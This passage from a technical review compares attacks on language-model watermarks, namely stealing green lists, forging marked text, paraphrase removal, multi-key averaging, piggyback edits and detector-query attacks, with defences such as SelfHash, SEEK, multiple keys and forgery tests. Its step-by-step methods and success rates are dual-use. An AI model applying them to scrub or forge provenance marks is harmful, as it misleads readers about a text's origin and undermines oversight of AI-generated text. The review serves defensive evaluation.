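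RLSpoofer needs only 100 examples, but it isn't always better than simple imitation. Attacking models trained to copy 10,000 marked rewrites scored 36% to 60% on the same watermark. RLSpoofer was clearly ahead for the two smallest models, but for the other three the two methods were within about 3 percentage points of each other. Simple imitation may be good enough if examples are easy to get.

### Testing the stolen rules in MarkSec

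Li and colleagues tested five stealing attacks on text from Llama 3.1 8B, with contexts of one or three tokens, γ at 0.25 or 0.5, and δ at 2. They used about 100 texts for each of the four combinations of context length and γ. The table gives the range of removal rates, measured as in MarkSec's other tests.

| Attack | Lost the watermark | Lost it and passed the quality check |
|---|---|---|
| B4 | 71–89% | 60–83% |
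| Jovanović and colleagues' method | 75–88% | 41–53% |
| Mixed-integer programming | 17–78% | 10–55% |
| Colour-aware substitution | 22–49% | 20–46% |
| De-Mark | 0–61% | 0–42% |

DIPPER without stolen information scored 59% to 80% on the stricter measure. B4 beat it in two of the four settings, by 13 and 3 percentage points, and lost by 2 or 3 points in the other two. With 100 texts per setting, the differences of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance. The other four attacks scored lower than DIPPER in all four settings.

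This doesn't contradict the large gains that Jovanović and colleagues found. They used long texts with a strong watermark, where DIPPER alone almost always failed and stolen scores could help a lot. The MarkSec texts were easier to scrub, so steering the paraphraser away from green tokens mostly made the writing worse. The two groups also judged quality differently. A clumsy paraphrase can keep the meaning and pass a similarity test but still get a low grade from a model that judges the writing.

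Forgery gave more extreme results. In MarkSec, the detector accepted at most 1% of the forgeries made with Jovanović and colleagues' method, compared with 80% or more in the original experiments against SelfHash. The weaker bias can't fully explain this difference, because Zhang and colleagues also set δ to 2, and the detector accepted 59% to 89% of the forgeries made with their version of the method when the attacking model shared the marked model's vocabulary. The MarkSec forgeries also averaged only about 2 out of 5 for quality, which suggests that something went wrong when Li and colleagues adapted the attack to their benchmark.

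The detector found the watermark in 98% to 100% of De-Mark's forgeries, but in only 56% to 80% of the texts that the watermarked model wrote in the same runs, so the forgeries carried a stronger watermark than the genuine texts. De-Mark probably pushed the text towards green tokens harder than the watermark does, and the quality of the writing fell. Only 47% to 64% of the forgeries were both detected as watermarked and good enough to meet the quality standard. An attacker can still succeed by generating several versions and keeping the best one, if the service reveals token probabilities.

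## Defences: wider contexts, self-hashing, secret keys and tests for forged text

### Wider contexts

The oldest proposal for keeping the green lists secret is to have more tokens determine each list. Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need about |V|^(1+h) tokens to tabulate every list by brute force, where |V| is the vocabulary size and h is the context width. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a one-token context, that is 2.5 billion tokens, and each additional context token multiplies the number by 50,000.

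The formula overstates the protection, though, because a forger doesn't need every list. In the stealing experiments, partial knowledge of the common contexts was enough to forge text.

A wider context also makes the watermark easier to damage. If five tokens determine each list, changing one token randomises the lists at the next five positions. With γ at 0.5 and every token green to begin with, the edit turns 2.5 of those five tokens red on average, on top of any change in the edited token's own colour. Kirchenbauer and colleagues called this "attack amplification" and advised using only two or three context tokens with the simple rule.

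For the average 200-token passage from the OPT experiment, a blind attacker needed about 53 edits to evade detection with a one-token context. With a five-token context, about 18 edits are enough, because each well-spaced edit randomises six positions instead of two.

### The minimum rule and self-hashing

In an appendix to their follow-up paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared three ways of turning several context tokens into one seed:

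- The additive rule is the sum rule, so replacing any token changes the seed.
- The skip rule uses only the token furthest to the left. Replacing the others has no effect, but inserting or deleting a word moves a different token into that position.
- The minimum rule uses the token with the smallest hash. Reordering the context has no effect, and if two of four context tokens disappear, the seed still has an even chance of staying the same.

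They tested the rules by having GPT-3.5 paraphrase the marked texts. Watermarks that used narrow contexts survived best. Widening the context made the additive rule much weaker, but the other two rules still worked well.

The minimum rule makes the text more repetitive, probably because one token with a small hash can determine the lists at several positions in a row. With self-hashing added and a width of 4, the text was as varied as under the basic one-token rule, and the watermark survived paraphrasing better. The group adopted this combination as SelfHash.

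The original paper had already described a similar rule and calculated that an edit would add only about one red token on average, however wide the context. Half of that comes from the edited token and half from the one later list that an edit changes on average.

But the same property helps an attacker, because a token's colour under SelfHash depends only on the token itself and whichever token has the smallest hash. The full table of colours therefore has |V|² entries, or 2.5 billion, the same as with a one-token context. The wider context only hides which entry applies, and Jovanović and colleagues could often work that out by comparing partial contexts.

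### Widening the context further

Shen, Huang and Wan (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks*, measured how a wider context affects SelfHash. They ran Jovanović and colleagues' stealing attack with 30,000 answers and tested removal by paraphrasing. The table gives the range over three datasets. The detector's false-positive rate was 0.1% in the forgery tests and 1% in the paraphrasing tests.

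| Seeding rule | Forgeries accepted | Still detected after DIPPER | Still detected after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token only | 83–91% | 65–89% | 56–73% |
| SelfHash, width 3 | 98–100% | 77–95% | 69–83% |
| SelfHash, width 4 | 85–95% | 67–91% | 59–74% |
| SelfHash, width 6 | 10–31% | 57–79% | 50–60% |
| Sum rule, width 4 | 17–26% | 29–35% | 14–39% |
| SEEK, width 6 | 7–18% | 78–96% | 69–86% |

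Widening SelfHash's context from 4 to 6 tokens made forgery far harder and reduced detection after DIPPER paraphrasing by only 10 to 12 percentage points. This is good evidence that width helps against an attacker with a fixed amount of data, but a determined attacker could cheaply collect many more answers.

Shen and colleagues designed SEEK to recover the lost resistance to removal. It relies on what they call equivalent texture keys, which are context tokens that can each supply the same seed. They create these by limiting the hash function to a few possible values, which makes ties common. With six context tokens and six possible values, about 1.6 tokens share the smallest hash on average, and an attacker has to change all of them to change the seed.

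In a test of this idea with eight context tokens, cutting the number of hash values to 16 raised detection after ChatGPT's paraphrasing from 49.5% to 78.9%. But 16 hash values allow only 16 green lists, which makes the writing repetitive. SEEK avoids this by dividing the vocabulary into as many groups as there are hash values and colouring each group separately. The third group, for example, gets one colouring if any context token hashes to 3 and a default colouring otherwise. With six groups and two colourings for each, there are 64 possible lists.

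In Shen and colleagues' headline comparison, replacing SelfHash at width 4 with SEEK reduces forgery on one dataset from 85% to 10%. Most of that improvement comes from the wider context, because SelfHash at width 6 already reduces it to 13%. SEEK's main advantage is against removal, where it raised detection after DIPPER by 17 to 25 points at equal width. A second DIPPER setting still reduced detection to between 37% and 53%.

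SEEK might do worse against an attack designed for it. Each token has only two possible colourings, and a yes-or-no fact about the context decides which one applies. An attacker who knows the hash function and everything else except the key could sort contexts by that fact, leaving about 100,000 colours to learn instead of 2.5 billion. Shen and colleagues tested the older stealing attack and a model trained to imitate marked text, neither of which deliberately uses this structure.

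### One secret key or several

A secret key prevents people from rebuilding the lists directly, but it doesn't prevent stealing. Jovanović and colleagues repeated their forgery attack on SelfHash with four different keys, using 10,000 queries for each, and succeeded 73% to 85% of the time.

Another defence is to use several keys at once. In the original proposal, the software picks one at random for each response. The detector tests the text against every key and raises its threshold to offset the added chance of a false alarm. With four keys, the threshold rises from a z-score of 4 to about 4.3, so a 200-token text with γ at 0.25 needs only about two more green tokens to be detected.

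Jovanović and colleagues considered a variant that switches between two keys at every token. The detector can't determine which key was used for each token, so it counts a token as green if it is green under either key. With γ at 0.25, an unmarked token is red under both keys with probability 0.75², so it counts as green about 44% of the time (1 − 0.75²). They noted that this was more than the share of green tokens in their single-key marked text, and called the setup impractical.

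That comparison is too harsh, because marked text also scores higher under the new count. Suppose 60% of its tokens are green under the key in use. Counting tokens that are green under either key raises this to 1 − 0.4 × 0.75, or 70%. For 200 tokens, the z-score falls from 11.4 with one key to 7.5 with two, so the detector would still flag the text, but the watermark would survive fewer edits.

Milis and colleagues later tested a version that switches between two keys in this way and combines their scores. When they replaced 10% of the words blindly, 34.4% of the texts escaped detection, compared with 8.6% for a single key.

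### How much several keys help

Using one key per response avoids this weakening, but test results differ on how well it prevents forgery. Jovanović and colleagues attacked SelfHash with 30,000 answers in total, so each key had marked only a fraction of them. Their success rates were 80% to 81% with two keys, 78% to 81% with three, and 68% and 73% on the two datasets with four. They suggested that the keys' patterns mostly appear in different contexts, so the attacker can learn them together with little conflict.

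Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, found that using several keys had a much larger effect. The same kind of attack succeeded 91% of the time against one key, 13% against three and almost never against more than seven. Their attacker collected only 2.2 million tokens, while Jovanović and colleagues' 30,000 answers could contain up to 24 million. Using several keys probably increases the amount of text an attacker needs without making stealing impossible.

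Using many keys also makes the watermark easier to remove. In Pang and colleagues' attack, the attacker asks the model for the next token many times in the same context. Each key favours different tokens, so their biases largely cancel out across the responses. The attacker can then choose tokens with approximately the model's original probabilities, which keeps the text fluent.

This attack succeeded 36% of the time with three keys and more than 97% of the time with more than seven. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had also suggested arranging the lists so that each word is green under exactly half the keys. That hides the bias from someone studying a large collection of text, but it should make the averaging attack more accurate.

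Pang and colleagues recommend limiting how many queries a user can make, which hinders both stealing and averaging. An attacker could get round this limit by opening many accounts, so Pang and colleagues also suggest verifying users' identities.

### Treating a match with several keys as a forgery

In *Mitigating Watermark Stealing Attacks in Generative Models via Multi-Key Watermarking*, Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025) use multiple keys to detect forged text. The provider marks each response with one randomly chosen key. An attacker who learns from a mixture of these responses tends to reproduce several keys' patterns at once. The detector treats a text that matches no key as unmarked, one that matches exactly one key as genuine, and one that matches two or more as forged.

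They also prove a limit on forgery by an attacker who can't tell which key marked which response. Suppose there are r keys and a forgery matches each one independently with probability a. The chance that it matches exactly one is

r · a · (1 − a)^(r−1)

This is largest when a = 1/r, where it equals (1 − 1/r)^(r−1). The bound is therefore 50% for two keys and about 42% for four, and it approaches 37% as more keys are added. The paper's introduction gives a stronger bound of 1/r, or 25% for four keys, but the theorem doesn't support it. The proof assumes that the matches are independent and equally likely, which may not be true of a forgery learned from real text.

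In the experiments, the attacker had 10,000 watermarked texts and tried to forge harmful answers. With four keys, the success rate against SelfHash fell from 75% to 26% on one set of requests and from 67% to 23% on another. The detector wrongly rejected at most 3% of genuine texts. Mixing four green-list rules as well as the keys reduced the success rates to 9% and 13%.

Aremu and colleagues then gave the attacker examples labelled with the key that had marked them. The attacker trained a classifier to sort other texts by key and learned from the largest group. 59% of the forgeries succeeded with 500 labelled examples per key, and 65% with 5,000. A real attacker would probably not have such labels, but the result shows that the defence depends on hiding which texts share a key. The defence also does nothing to stop Pang and colleagues' averaging attack, which already worked about a third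 of the time with three keys.

### What a public detector gives away

Kirchenbauer and colleagues warned in 2023 that a provider offering a private detector to the public would need to watch for users who submit many slight variations of the same text. Pang and colleagues measured what such users could achieve if the detector returned a score.

To remove the watermark, the attacker looked at the marked model's five most likely tokens at each step and used the detector's scores to avoid green ones. When half the vocabulary is green (γ = 0.5), there is a 97% chance that at least one of five tokens is red. The attack succeeded every time against the green-list watermark, took about 2.4 detector queries per token, and produced text about as fluent as ordinary marked text. To forge the watermark, the attacker took candidate tokens from a local model and used the detector's scores to favour green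 ones. This succeeded 98% of the time with about three queries per token.

Pang and colleagues' proposed defence adds noise to the detector's score, so that replacing one token no longer gives a clear signal. The text and a secret key determine the noise, so the same text always returns the same result and the attacker can't average the noise away. In their test, this stopped the forgery attack completely and lowered the detector's accuracy only from 98.2% to 97.2%. It was less effective against removal. They also acknowledged that a forger could replace several tokens at a time to change the score more, though this would take many more queries.

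Milis and colleagues' results from October 2026 make public detection look less dangerous if the detector returns only yes or no. Their forger rewrote human answers without first stealing the green lists. It succeeded against the green-list watermark 0.4% of the time with no detector, 1.1% with a yes-or-no detector and 79% with a detector that scored each token. A detector that returns one overall probability is almost as risky as one that scores each token.

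A yes-or-no detector shows a forger who has already stolen the lists which of several attempts have worked. It is less useful for removal, because plain paraphrasing already works well on short texts.

### Publishing only half of the watermark

Milis and colleagues also proposed a compromise in which the provider marks each token with one of two keys and publishes a detector for only one of them. An attacker who uses the public detector mostly changes the public score. The provider first checks the combined score, then tests whether the public and private scores differ by more than chance would explain. The public score tends to be too high in forged text and too low in scrubbed text.

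The main experiments used TextSeal, a Meta watermark that doesn't add a bias to green tokens, though the method also worked on a two-key green-list version. The private check caught most attackers who ignored it. A more careful forger, who could see every token's public score and pushed the total only moderately past the threshold, passed both checks up to 45% of the time.

The imbalance test doesn't help against someone who learns the watermark from a collection of marked text, because that attacker imitates both keys equally. On TextSeal, a wider context did protect against such forgeries, which usually succeeded with a context of two tokens but at most 3% of the time with three.

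### Small edits to genuine text

A forger may not need to learn the watermark. In what Pang and colleagues call a piggyback attack, the attacker asks the watermarked model for a harmless text, then changes a few words to make it false or offensive. In one example, edits turned a genuine passage about Alan Turing into one about an American born in 1950, and its z-score stayed at 5.98.

They automated this by having GPT-4 change fewer than three words in each marked text to reverse or falsify its meaning. About 94% of the altered texts kept a z-score above 4. Of the 100 they read, 92 were fluent and had an inaccurate or opposite meaning. In another test, they could insert offensive words equal to more than 20% of a typical text's original length before the detector stopped flagging it.

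These results follow from the watermark's resistance to editing. Under the basic rule, replacing two single-token words in an average 200-token OPT passage can turn at most four tokens red. The z-score falls from 8.4 to about 7.8, still far above the threshold. A context wide enough to prevent this would also let ordinary edits destroy the watermark. Aremu and colleagues' detector would also accept the altered text, because the text still matches only the key that marked the original.

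Pang and colleagues suggest adding a digital signature, which can prove that a text is exactly what the provider's model wrote. But an attacker who wants to hide the text's origin can invalidate the signature by changing a single character, so the provider would still need the watermark to find edited copies.

### Looking for traces of forgery

Another defence is to test whether a high-scoring text looks as if it was forged by someone who learned the watermark from examples. Gloaguen and colleagues proposed statistical tests for this in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2025). According to Aremu and colleagues, these tests look for overrepresented token patterns and unusual frequencies of short word sequences.

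The stealing attacks suggest why such traces would exist. A forger can estimate which tokens are green more accurately for contexts that appeared often in the collected answers than for rare ones. Forged text should therefore have more green tokens after common sequences than after rare ones. The real watermark uses the key to add the same bias in both cases. However, the range of plausible next words also varies with the context, and a test has to allow for that.

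A weak trace takes a lot of text to detect. If the correlation between a token's colour and the frequency of its context were 0.1, a simple test with a 1% false-alarm rate would need about 1,300 tokens to catch 90% of forgeries. If a better-informed attacker halved the correlation, the test would need about 5,200. A provider could pool several suspicious texts to reach these lengths, but only if the same forger probably wrote them all.

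Aremu and colleagues, who were arguing for their own alternative, consider these tests to require a lot of computation and to be of limited use in preventing forgery. A more basic limitation is that the tests rely on signs that the forger learned the watermark incompletely. A piggyback attacker leaves no such signs, because the marked model wrote nearly all of the text.
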